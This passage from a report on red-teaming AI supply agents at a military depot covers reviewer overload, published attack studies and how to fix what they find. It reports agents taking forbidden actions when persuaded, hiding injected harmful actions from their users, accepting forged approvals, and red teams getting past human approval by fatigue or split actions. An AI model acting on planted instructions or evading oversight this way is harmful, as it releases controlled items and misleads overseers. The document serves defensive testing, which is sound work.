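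That calculation ignores the one-hour limit. A referral that arrives one hour into the surge has 20 cases ahead of it and waits half an hour. One that arrives after two hours has 40 ahead of it and waits a full hour. From then until the surge ends, about one in three new referrals will expire. In a three-hour surge, 20 referrals expire without review, so the reviewers clear the rest of the backlog in four hours instead of six. If the reviewers take the oldest case first, the cases they reach late in the surge have waited almost an hour, so the stock counts attached to them may be out of date.

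These sums also assume that referrals arrive evenly and that every review takes six minutes, but real referrals arrive in bunches and some take much longer to review. The table uses a standard queueing formula (M/M/4) that allows for both kinds of variation but assumes a steady average rate and no expiry.

| Referrals an hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait | Share that would wait over an hour |
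|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 3 minutes | Almost none |
| 36 | 90% | 12 minutes | 1% |
| 38 | 95% | 27 minutes | 12% |
| 39 | 97.5% | 57 minutes | 35% |

Waiting times rise steeply near full capacity, even without a surge. An increase from 38 to 39 referrals an hour doubles the average wait. The depot has enough capacity for 38 an hour, but some of those referrals would expire while waiting. The depot can also reach full capacity without any extra referrals. If one reviewer is ill, capacity falls to 30 an hour, the same as the normal load, and a backlog that builds up by chance may never clear.

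An owner who sees that reviewers have a quarter of their time free may be tempted to cut a post. The remaining reviewers would cope on most days, so the saving would look harmless until the next surge in exceptions.

### Requests that come back

An expired request often comes back because the unit still needs the pumps. Suppose 60 referrals arrived in the past hour, and 20 expired because the reviewers can clear only 40 an hour. The surge is now over, and only 30 new referrals arrive each hour. The table shows what happens if each expired referral comes back once or twice, assuming that every referral beyond the reviewers' limit of 40 expires.

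| | Past hour | Next hour | Hour after | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each expired referral returns once | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Each expired referral returns twice | 60 | 70 | 90 | 130 |

A referral could easily return twice if a clerk re-enters the request and the agent also retries it. The load then shrinks if it starts below 50 an hour and grows if it starts above 50, so the overload can continue after the surge ends.

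Computer scientists call this a metastable failure. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates one with numbers close to the depot's. The simulated server could handle 35 requests in each time step and normally received 30, and a retry program repeated any unanswered request every four steps. The server recovered from a small surge. After a larger one, the backlog kept growing because the server was processing repeats of requests it had already answered. Handling original requests before repeats can prevent the collapse without adding capacity. A depot team should therefore record the order in which reviewers take cases, and how often a reviewer spends six minutes on a request that a colleague has already settled.

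Spare capacity doesn't always prevent this. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that normally ran at half its capacity, then sent it requests at one and a half times its capacity for ten minutes. The server recovered within half an hour of the surge when its queue was limited to 35 requests, but not when the limit was 150. This was probably because clients gave up and retried after five seconds. A full queue of 150 took about 15 seconds to work through, so most answers came too late, while a queue of 35 took 3.5 seconds. By the same logic, any queue longer than 40 at the depot contains cases that will expire before a reviewer reaches them.

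Persistent overloads have caused serious outages. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and the longest failure lasted over three days. Persistent overloads accounted for at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade. In more than half the cases studied, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for instance by dropping requests. Because the sample comes mainly from public incident reports, it shows that these overloads can be severe but not how often surges turn into them.

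The AWS outage of October 2025 followed the same pattern. It began with a race condition, which engineers had dealt with by 2:25 a.m. A system that manages physical servers then tried to re-establish contact with so many of them that the work timed out and went back in the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse". The company had no established recovery procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting machines. By 5:28, three hours after the fix, the system had re-established contact with all the servers.

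The depot's queue is much slower than a data centre's, which gives people time to intervene. A clerk whose request has expired twice may phone the depot instead of entering it again, and a commander can order units to stop resubmitting. That makes a runaway overload less likely. But if units also use agents to send their requests, the repeats could be automatic, which would make the depot more like a data centre.

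### When nobody answers in time

A referral expires after an hour under the depot's policy, but the policy doesn't specify what then happens to the request. The software still has to take some default action, even if nobody chose it, and each of the obvious options can cause trouble.

| Default action | What happens to the request | How it can harm the mission or break policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | It stays open and no stock moves | Stranded trucks stay stranded, and any pumps set aside for them are unavailable to other units |
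| Refuse | The unit gets a rejection | A unit goes without parts that a reviewer would have approved, or asks again and adds to the queue |
| Retry | It goes back to the reviewers | It takes time from newer cases and can keep the overload going |
| Release | The stock leaves without a review | A controlled item leaves without approval, or the reserve falls below five days' supply |

Holding is probably the safest choice for an encrypted radio, because the agent can still release it later. Holding may be a poor choice for a drug that a field hospital needs within the hour. Releasing the drug might save a patient, but it would still violate policy if the drug is a controlled item. If the agent releases items by default, every overload also leads it to release items that nobody approved.

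*SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system of coding agents, suggests that when a person doesn't reply in time, the system could skip the step, abort, proceed with its best effort or ask a second reviewer. Proceeding is less risky for code that people can still check before using it than for pumps already on a truck. The catalogue of responses in *SHIELDA* (2025) also covers what to do about steps the agent has already taken. If the depot agent booked a truck and set stock aside before the referral expired, refusing the request also requires cancelling the booking and releasing the stock.

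The code behind a default action may be faulty, since it rarely runs on a normal day. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 randomly chosen failures in five widely used data systems. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly.

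In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code was empty or only logged the error, shut down the whole system over a minor error, or contained a developer's note that it was unfinished. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures, including these 35%. The systems were databases and similar software, so the percentages may not apply to agents. But a depot agent also needs ordinary code to deal with an expired referral, and that code could easily log the expiry and do nothing else. The request would then go unanswered without anyone having decided to refuse it.

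Testing for this sort of fault takes little effort. A tester can let one referral of each type expire on a quiet day and follow what happens to it. Yuan and colleagues found that 98% of all the failures could be reproduced on three machines or fewer, so a small copy of the depot's system might be enough for many of these tests.

### Reviewers under load

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers take about six minutes per case, but in a surge they may speed up. Four people have 240 minutes between them in an hour, so they could clear 60 referrals by spending four minutes on each. No backlog would form and nothing would expire, but the reviewers might miss a false stock count they would normally catch.

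Little direct evidence exists on people who review an agent's decisions. The best measurements come from hospitals, where software warns staff about problems such as dangerous drug combinations. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these drug warnings (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Many overrides are reasonable, because the clinician has information the software lacks. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, and the researchers found no consistent measure of alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention as warnings multiply.

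*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to try to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of new reminders didn't decline over time. The study was observational, so other differences between the clinicians may explain part of the result.

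If the same is true of the depot, the number of referrals may affect reviewers' attention less than the number of warnings on each referral and the share of referrals they have seen before. Resubmitted requests would then both lengthen the queue and teach reviewers that much of it is repetition. A red team can check this by varying these three factors separately.

Nursing research offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, 30 of 48 studies of alerts found mainly negative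 effects, 14 found positive effects and four had mixed results.

A referral differs from these alerts because handling it is the reviewer's main job, not an interruption. Fatigue may also cause the opposite error. A tired doctor dismisses the warning because that is the quickest way to let the work continue, and a tired reviewer probably approves the request for the same reason.

The military evidence is mostly opinion and argument. Shackelford and Lilly (2026), both Army officers with logistics experience, warn in *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data* that command posts are already saturated with information and that unfiltered AI recommendations could overwhelm decision-makers, but they don't measure the effect.

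Richard and colleagues argue that an operator who is present is supervising a system only if they also understand what it is doing and have the authority and time to stop it. In one of their military scenarios, an AI system keeps reassigning tasks as units' circumstances change. The number of items each officer must watch depends on how fast the system produces them, not on how many officers there are. Officers therefore have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest, and approval can become routine. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and they leave open how to test whether supervision works, partly because that requires experiments on people.

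It still exposes a gap in the depot's rules. A person must approve the release of a controlled item, but a click after three seconds counts as approval, so a rule checker would pass every such release.

### Finding the limit

A capacity test should last long enough for the problem to appear. If the red team sent 60 referrals an hour for only one hour, the test would end with 20 cases waiting, no wait longer than half an hour and nothing expired, so the depot would seem to cope. The first referrals expire only after three hours. The team should also test rates such as 36 and 38 an hour, which seem safe in theory, and remove a reviewer during some runs.

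Long tests take up a lot of reviewers' time, so it helps to run a model first. Isaacs and colleagues use a mathematical model that takes seconds, then a simulation that takes minutes, to find settings likely to cause a collapse. They then try those settings on increasingly realistic systems. They add that people who run such services have little trust in the models until a test of the real system confirms them. The depot team could use the same approach to choose a few surges worth a full day of the reviewers' time.

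To test whether reviewers are still paying attention, the team can mix in referrals that should be rejected, such as a request for a controlled radio from a unit that already has a spare. If reviewers reject 18 out of 20 of these on a normal day but only 11 out of 20 in a surge, they are missing more bad referrals as they work faster, which waiting times alone wouldn't show. Richard and colleagues advise measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording why, which would help show whether the rejections were for good reasons.

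Some test runs should have no human answering the agent's referrals. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a summary of guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes an unavailable human checker and exhausted resources among its test categories. It suggests measuring how quickly an agent detects and reports that no human is available. If an agent keeps sending referrals to an empty office for an hour before any of them expire, nobody knows to call in more staff during that hour.

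The team should keep measuring after the surge. If reviewers clear 40 cases an hour, the depot's queue after three hours at 60 referrals an hour should empty within about six hours of referrals returning to 30 an hour. If the queue is still growing by then, the team should look for requests that are coming back and check whether the reviewers are clearing 40 cases an hour.

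## What have red-team tests of comparable agents found?

The closest published evidence comes from agents that serve customers, none of which handled military supplies. An airline's agent reads a request, looks up a booking, applies written rules and changes the booking or refuses. The depot's agent does much the same with a request for fuel pumps. Researchers have attacked customer-service agents thousands of times in simulation, and one AI company let its staff and a newsroom try to cheat an agent that ran a small real shop.

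### A requester who knows the rules

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes CRAFT, an automated red team built at IBM. CRAFT plays a customer who wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't allow it. One component reads the policy and picks out the rules that block the request. Two others plan what the customer should claim and what to avoid mentioning. A fourth talks to the agent and adapts to its replies.

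The researchers needed cases in which they knew exactly which action was forbidden. They started with τ-bench, a benchmark that lists the correct actions for each customer's request. They ran an agent on all 50 airline requests without giving it the policy, then compared its actions with that list. They checked by hand whether each action that wasn't on the list, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, violated the policy. This gave them 20 airline cases. For retail, they added a rule that the agent must verify a customer's identity before doing anything sensitive, which produced 30 more cases.

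A depot team could build tests in the same way from old requests. The team would run the agent without the policy, and a logistician would check by hand each release that the real depot had not made, because some of these would be ordinary mistakes.

Nakash and colleagues ran each case four times, for a total of 80 airline runs. When the requester asked for the forbidden action without any planned tactics, GPT-4o took it in 42.5% of runs. Against CRAFT, it did so in 70.0%. Emotional appeals succeeded in 50% of runs and a well-known general-purpose jailbreak in 35%, which is less often than the plain request. When the researchers removed the component that reads the policy, CRAFT's success rate fell to 55%, so knowing the rules contributed a good deal.

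The retail results were very different. GPT-4o never skipped the identity check with a plain requester and skipped it in 2.5% of runs with CRAFT. Perhaps a single yes-or-no step is easier to enforce than airline rules, which give a customer more to argue about. If so, the depot's rule on controlled items should hold up better than its judgment about which requests are urgent. But the result also depended on the model, since Qwen2.5-70B skipped the check in 31.7% of runs.

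All five models in the study date from 2024, so these percentages are out of date. The attacker could also read the full policy, which an outsider might not have.

### One try or many

An attack success rate usually describes a single try, but a unit whose request is refused can ask again. Testers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If every try has the same chance p, and the tries are independent, then:

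pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Repeated attempts are rarely independent. If every attempt in the airline tests had a 70% chance of making GPT-4o fail, four attempts would have made it fail at least once in 99% of cases. The actual figure was 85% because GPT-4o resisted all four attempts in three of the 20 cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for strong attacks on a newer model. One attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

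In a baseline test for *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a competition between automated attackers and defenders, one small model faced 50 attacks in each of 21 scenarios. Attackers won more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% in nine, including three in which they never won. A tester could make the same agent look safe or highly vulnerable by choosing different scenarios, so a red team should report results for each scenario as well as an average.

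### Persuasion on newer models

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a similar test with more recent models. The simulated customer can't see the store's policy and has to discover its limits by talking to the agent. The customer has a plausible story and a list of tactics to try as the agent resists, including urgency and claims of earlier approval. In one scenario, the customer wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the approval that the policy requires.

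| Model | Failures with a plain requester | Failures with a persistent, adaptive requester | Failures when an honest task came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |

These rates can't be compared directly with CRAFT's because they count more kinds of failure. After the customer runs out of tactics, they ask for something the policy allows, and the agent also fails if it doesn't provide it. Some of the failures therefore come from agents that resisted the manipulation but didn't fulfill the legitimate request. At the depot, an agent would fail this way if a unit exaggerated once and the agent then didn't issue the six pumps the unit was entitled to.

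The last column is the most worrying for logistics. In those runs, the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate task, which raised the failure rate by an average of 17 percentage points across six models. Conversation length doesn't seem to explain the increase. In conversations of similar length, two of the models failed 40% of the time without the legitimate task and 57% of the time with it. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues sent two models the full policy again just before the attack, it made almost no difference.

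Almost every unit that deals with a depot has a long record of honest requests. An agent that remembers this record may check those units' requests less carefully, so a test that uses only unfamiliar requesters may make the agent look more careful than it is.

### Instructions planted in documents

People who can't talk to an agent may still be able to attack it by writing something it reads. The largest public test of such attacks, and of direct persuasion, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their policies. They competed for about $170,000 in prizes and attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model eventually failed at every kind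 of task.

Attacks made in direct conversation succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside material. The gap was wider when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action, with rates of 4.2% and 36.8%. These averages seem to count sessions rather than individual attempts, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. Either way, the comparison matters for the depot because suppliers, carriers and other units write most of what its agent reads.

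Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a harder follow-up in which the attacker had to cause a harmful action and also keep the agent's final message from revealing it. In one scenario, an email assistant marks a message about an urgent contract deadline as read, then gives its user a normal-looking summary that omits the deadline. Across 272,000 attempts on 13 models, the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

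The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An enemy without access to the depot's agent could therefore develop attacks on a robust public model. However, Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound, because attackers saw the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger.

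Resistance to planted instructions has since improved a lot, at least in some models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports July 2026 results in which an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 tests of browser agents. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark, which, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed, draws on 1,130 attack patterns in 28 scenarios. Stored attacks can't adjust to a new model, so a determined red team might succeed more often.

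Planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases within 15 attempts, while the model failed 28% of the persuasion tests in TACT-Bench. The tests measure different things, but the gap makes sense. A model can learn that a supplier's delivery note has no authority to give it orders, but it can't treat a requester the same way, because its job is to do what requesters ask within the rules.

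### What Microsoft's red team exploited most

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published in June 2026, draws on a year of attacks by the company's red team on deployed agents. The team most consistently exploited the step at which a person is supposed to approve an action.

Red teamers got past human approval in several ways. They wore people down with repeated approval requests. They exploited systems that let the model decide whether to ask for approval, since it sometimes doesn't ask. They also split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to need review. In several cases, outside material led to serious harm, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after someone started the agent.

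The depot is exposed to all of this because its reviewers can be overloaded, its agent has some discretion over what to refer, and its units can split orders. The Microsoft team also found that agents often revealed how they worked when asked, sometimes including what triggers an approval request. CRAFT's attacker started with a copy of the policy, and a real attacker might get much of it by asking the agent.

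Microsoft reports that its team bypassed human approval at "very high frequency" but gives no numbers. The Pentagon's medical pilot counted findings but not attempts. Both are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often an agent would fail.

### Arguments that no person would believe

Human red teams tend to try things that would fool a human, but in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft looked for arguments that would fool only a machine. They used a cut-down version of Magentic Marketplace, the simulated market in which shopping agents favoured the first offer. They had a language model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from climate science to ancient trade routes, into about 30,000 bargaining tactics.

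AI buyers then used the tactics on AI sellers of coffee beans. A bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so any price in between suited both. Some buyers cited an invented treaty that capped the price, and others claimed that a technical fault limited what they could pay. GPT-5 never sold at a loss in 1,000 rounds without such tactics. When buyers used them, it sold at a loss in 0.5% of interactions, compared with 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

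Huang and colleagues write that the tactics "consistently compromised even frontier models", which overstates one loss in 200. The method is still valuable to a red team. A logistician might never think to test whether a unit could sway an agent by citing an imaginary treaty on fuel pumps, because the claim is so absurd. A rule checker might also miss the error, because selling at too low a price can be a wrong decision without violating policy.

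### Automated red teams and their scorers

CRAFT and TACT-Bench both use AI systems as attackers, which makes it practical to repeat a test whenever the agent changes. Most such tools save the attacks that worked. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead save an explanation of why the attack worked, what condition it needs and what evidence would prove the explanation wrong. They tested this on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running on three models. With one attempt per new case, attacks based on the explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method. Repairs aimed at the conditions cut the attack success rate by 41 percentage points on one of the three test sets.

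In the depot case, a stored request for a particular encrypted radio would become useless when the radio's stock number changed, but the explanation that the urgent path never checks substitutes would still apply.

The choice of attacker affects the result. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) finds that an agent is good at criticising attacks on itself but poor at thinking of new ones, so it helps to have a separate attacker propose them, even one that runs on the same model. Some models also refuse to attack, which would make the defending agent look secure when it hadn't been tested. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests banking agents, avoids using Claude Fable 5 as the fraudster because it often declines the role.

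*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the red-teaming tools themselves, using 10 real applications and 46 scenarios. In one case study, a tool called Promptfoo posed as an ordinary employee and asked an office agent for figures from a management-only memo. The agent refused and asked for authorisation. Promptfoo then claimed that a project lead had approved the request. The agent accepted this without finding any record of it, got the figures from a second agent and posted them to the group. The attack took five messages. The same thing could happen at the depot if a clerk said that a major had approved a controlled radio.

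In the other case study, Promptfoo sent ten messages to a coding agent and failed to obtain a secret key. Zhou and colleagues point out that this result shows only that Promptfoo didn't succeed under these conditions. They also record crashes and other failed runs separately, because an attack that never reached the agent doesn't test its resistance.

It can be hard to tell whether an attack worked. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes scorers that look for telltale phrases in the agent's reply. They catch about 90% of real successes but also wrongly count about 30% of failures as successes. Suppose a team makes 1,000 attempts and 50 succeed. The scorer would correctly report 45 successes and wrongly report 285 of the 950 failures as successes, so about 86% of its 330 reported successes would be false.

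AI judges can be unreliable too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared their verdicts with those of humans on 6,442 samples and found that, on average, the AI judges did only slightly better than chance and overstated the attackers' success. Tests of agents have produced much better figures, probably because an agent's actions leave firmer evidence than the tone of a reply. In *Risky-Bench* (2026), human reviewers corrected fewer than 5% of automated verdicts. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a second AI judge agreed with the first on 89.3% of 178 attempts, but two AI judges can still make the same mistake. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges tend to accept an agent's confident report that it has finished a task, even when the system's records show otherwise. A depot team should therefore count a radio as released only if the stock record shows that it left.

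### The vending-machine trials

The closest real-world equivalent of an attack on a depot agent may be a vending machine experiment made public in June 2025. The AI company Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices. Its instructions, quoted in *Project Vend* on Simon Willison's Weblog, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff soon talked it into selling metal cubes at a heavy loss.

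Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better stock records and another AI agent as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and little to the chief executive. After the chief executive was added, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. An armed force that used a second AI agent to relieve its human reviewers could have the same problem.

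The Wall Street Journal tried both versions over three weeks, starting in mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern wrote, in an account carried by To Vima, that the first version kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could message it, but its resistance weakened once nearly 70 journalists had access. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it to hold a free-for-all. Another told it that charging for goods broke a company rule he had made up, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation and gave it away, and its losses passed $1,000.

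The second version had a newer model and the AI chief executive, and at first it refused such requests. Then a reporter produced forged board papers suspending the chief executive's authority and stopping all sales for profit. The two agents discussed the papers, accepted them, and made everything free again. A depot's agent might receive an equally official-looking message saying the five-day reserve no longer applies.

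Nobody counted the failed attempts in these trials, so the success rate is unknown. The journalists were also enjoying themselves and risked nothing, and Anthropic told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude. Anthropic's staff had gradually lost interest in tricking Claudius, which is partly why the company invited the journalists. If a depot uses the same red team for months, the team may also get bored and find fewer faults.

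### What carries over to military logistics

The percentages from these tests don't apply directly to military logistics agents, because they depend on the policy, model and scenarios tested. Most of the attacks also relied on words, so the results provide little evidence about badly timed stock counts or a flood of referrals. The kinds of weakness found are more likely to apply, though military conditions could make each one more or less serious.

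When requesters used no special tactics, GPT-4o took forbidden actions in 42.5% of CRAFT's airline runs, and newer models failed 12% to 22% of the time in TACT-Bench. Military users are vetted and depots can trace their requests, so few supply clerks would risk their careers by inventing board papers. But vetting does less to stop honest users from asking for something the rules forbid.

A closed network keeps most strangers away from the agent, but suppliers still have to send in delivery notes and part descriptions. Isolation may also force the depot to run a smaller or older model than the public can use. In the coffee-bean test, the small model lost money about 34 times as often as GPT-5 did.

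The competitors in these tests had a few weeks, while a hostile state's intelligence service could spend a year building a copy of the depot and rehearsing on it. But it would first have to steal some of the information that the competitions gave attackers, such as the exact action to trigger.

Higher stakes lower the acceptable attack success rate. Suppose an enemy gets the agent to read one doctored delivery note a day, and each has a 0.5% chance of working. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works within a year is about 84%. One success against a vending machine agent might lose a PlayStation, but the harm at a depot depends on what the agent can release before a person notices. Published success rates don't measure that, because they count a box of tyres and an encrypted radio as one success each.

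## How do findings become technical fixes and changed policy?

Suppose the red team reports that the depot's agent released an encrypted radio without approval. The agent had checked whether the ordinary radio the unit asked for was controlled, but not the encrypted one it shipped. The quickest response would be to add a reminder to its instructions that controlled items need approval, but that might not change what the agent does.

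### From report to closure

The owners first reproduce the fault from the saved state in the report. If it appears in ten runs out of ten, the cause is probably in ordinary software. If it appears in only three, the model's variability is probably part of the cause, and the owners will need many more runs to show that a fix worked.

They then rate the fault's severity. The rating should depend on what the agent can release, whether the depot can get it back, who can trigger the fault and how soon anyone would notice. Any clerk can trigger the radio fault unintentionally by accepting substitutes on an urgent request, and a lost encrypted radio could expose other units' messages. The radio fault should therefore rank above one that lets a skilled intruder obtain $60,000 of tyres.

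While the owners look for the cause, they can limit the harm, for instance by switching off substitution for urgent requests so that the agent refers these to reviewers. This takes up reviewers' time, but the owners can make the change the same day.

Each cause of a finding needs an owner with the power to change it. A contractor can add a missing check but can't decide who may approve a substitute. One person should stay responsible for the whole finding. Otherwise, the contractor may mark it as fixed while the policy question remains open. After the change, the red team tests again, and the owners record the remaining risk so that the responsible official can decide whether to accept it.

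### Finding the cause

The same bad release can have causes in five places:

- **The model.** The agent has the right record and the right rule, and releases the radio anyway. A different model might not.
- **The surrounding software.** The urgent path never looks up the substitute's control status, so any model could make the same mistake.
- **The data.** The software looks up the status, but the catalogue wrongly lists the encrypted radio as uncontrolled.
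- **The authority granted.** The release command accepts a controlled item without an approval, so nothing stops an earlier mistake.
- **The policy.** The rules don't specify which checks an urgent request may skip, or who may approve a substitute.

Testers can separate the possible causes by changing one at a time. If the agent still releases the radio when testers give it the correct status, the missing lookup doesn't fully explain the failure. At the depot, the software, the authority and the policy all contributed, so if only the software were fixed, another mistake could still trigger the release command.

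Better data can matter more than a better model. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* compared two outside checks on agents' actions. The check that used only the content of messages and files was correct in 68.8% of cases. The check that also had access to the organisation's hidden records, such as who was allowed to see each document, was correct in 93.0%.

A safeguard can also cause failures. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) describe a system in which a second model guides a customer-service agent through a procedure. They traced 18 failed runs. In ten, the guiding model handed the customer to a human too early. In the other eight, the agent skipped a handover at a point between the guide's checks.

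### Repairing the three depot faults

The substitution, simultaneous-request and overload faults each need a change to the software and a change to the rules.

| Fault | Technical fix | Policy change |
|---|---|---|
| An urgent request gets an encrypted radio that nobody approved | Check the control status of the item that is about to leave, on every path. Make the release command refuse a controlled item without a matching approval. | State that urgency never removes the need for approval. Name who may approve a controlled substitute, including at night. |
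| Two simultaneous requests for 24 pumps leave only 16 | Check the stock and reserve the pumps in one step that no other request can interrupt. Cancel reservations that the agent doesn't use within ten minutes. | Name who may draw on the five-day reserve, and how far down. |
| 60 referrals an hour reach reviewers who can handle 40 | Limit how many cases enter the queue, merge repeated requests, and hold the rest without moving any stock. | Set staffing levels for a surge, the order in which reviewers take cases, and the default action for each type of request. |

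With the second fix, the truck company's request reserves 24 of the 64 pumps, which leaves 40 available for the engineers' request. Releasing another 24 would leave 16, so that request goes to a reviewer. Without the policy change, the reviewer might have no authority to release any pumps, even if 50 more were due in the morning.

Limiting intake protects the reviewers from a growing queue but doesn't give them more time. To handle 60 referrals an hour and keep a quarter of their time spare, the depot would need eight reviewers instead of four. If it can't find them, the policy has to state whose requests wait. For a request that can't safely be held, such as a field hospital's request for a drug, the software could phone an on-call officer well before the hour runs out. The depot should also tell units that it is holding their requests, because they will probably ask again if they hear nothing.

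The first two fixes send more cases to reviewers, which makes the third fault more likely. The owners should therefore test all three fixes together.

### Why enforce a rule outside the model?

An instruction is only one part of the text that affects what a model does. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for relying on instructions to make a model follow a policy. The paper accepts such prompts as guidance but recommends a hard mechanism wherever the policy is precise enough to support one.

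At the depot, the hard mechanism would be ordinary software between the agent and the release command. When the agent proposes a release, the software checks the proposal against the stock records and the rule, then either passes it on or returns a refusal with the reason, so that the agent can try something else. The software makes the same decision however the agent arrived at its proposal. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) build such a system, FORGE, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, and treat the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) adds that an attacker can't write text that makes the rule checker ignore its rules, because the rules lie outside the text that the model reads.

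Outside checks help most when someone is lying. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested airline agents on a task in which a customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs with outside checks, and in at most one run in 16 without them. The checks used the booking record instead of the customer's account.

A false record, such as the halved consumption figure for fuel pumps, can still defeat such a check. *ConfGuard* (2026) partly addresses this problem for agents that plan maintenance by rejecting values that are physically inconsistent with a model of the equipment. The depot could similarly compare recorded pump use with the number of trucks in service and the distance they drive.

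Like the rule checker that scores test runs, this software can enforce only precise rules. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can check from current records and the proposed action, which excludes "send the pumps where they are needed most". A program can confirm that a clerk marked a request urgent, but it can't easily tell whether the request was urgent.

An agent can also do harm within the rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) attacked a banking agent by planting instructions to pay an attacker. Their rules stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the rules allowed. The equivalent at the depot would be sending pumps to a genuine unit that has no use for them.

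The owners must also decide what happens if the check breaks. Reddy and colleagues' software lets the action go ahead, while *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* blocks it. Blocking is safer for an encrypted radio, but if the depot blocked every request and referred it, four reviewers would receive 300 cases an hour. Even a working check doesn't help if the agent can bypass it. FORGE controls only the actions that pass through its monitored points, so it would not stop a release made through a second, forgotten command.

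### Measured benefits and costs

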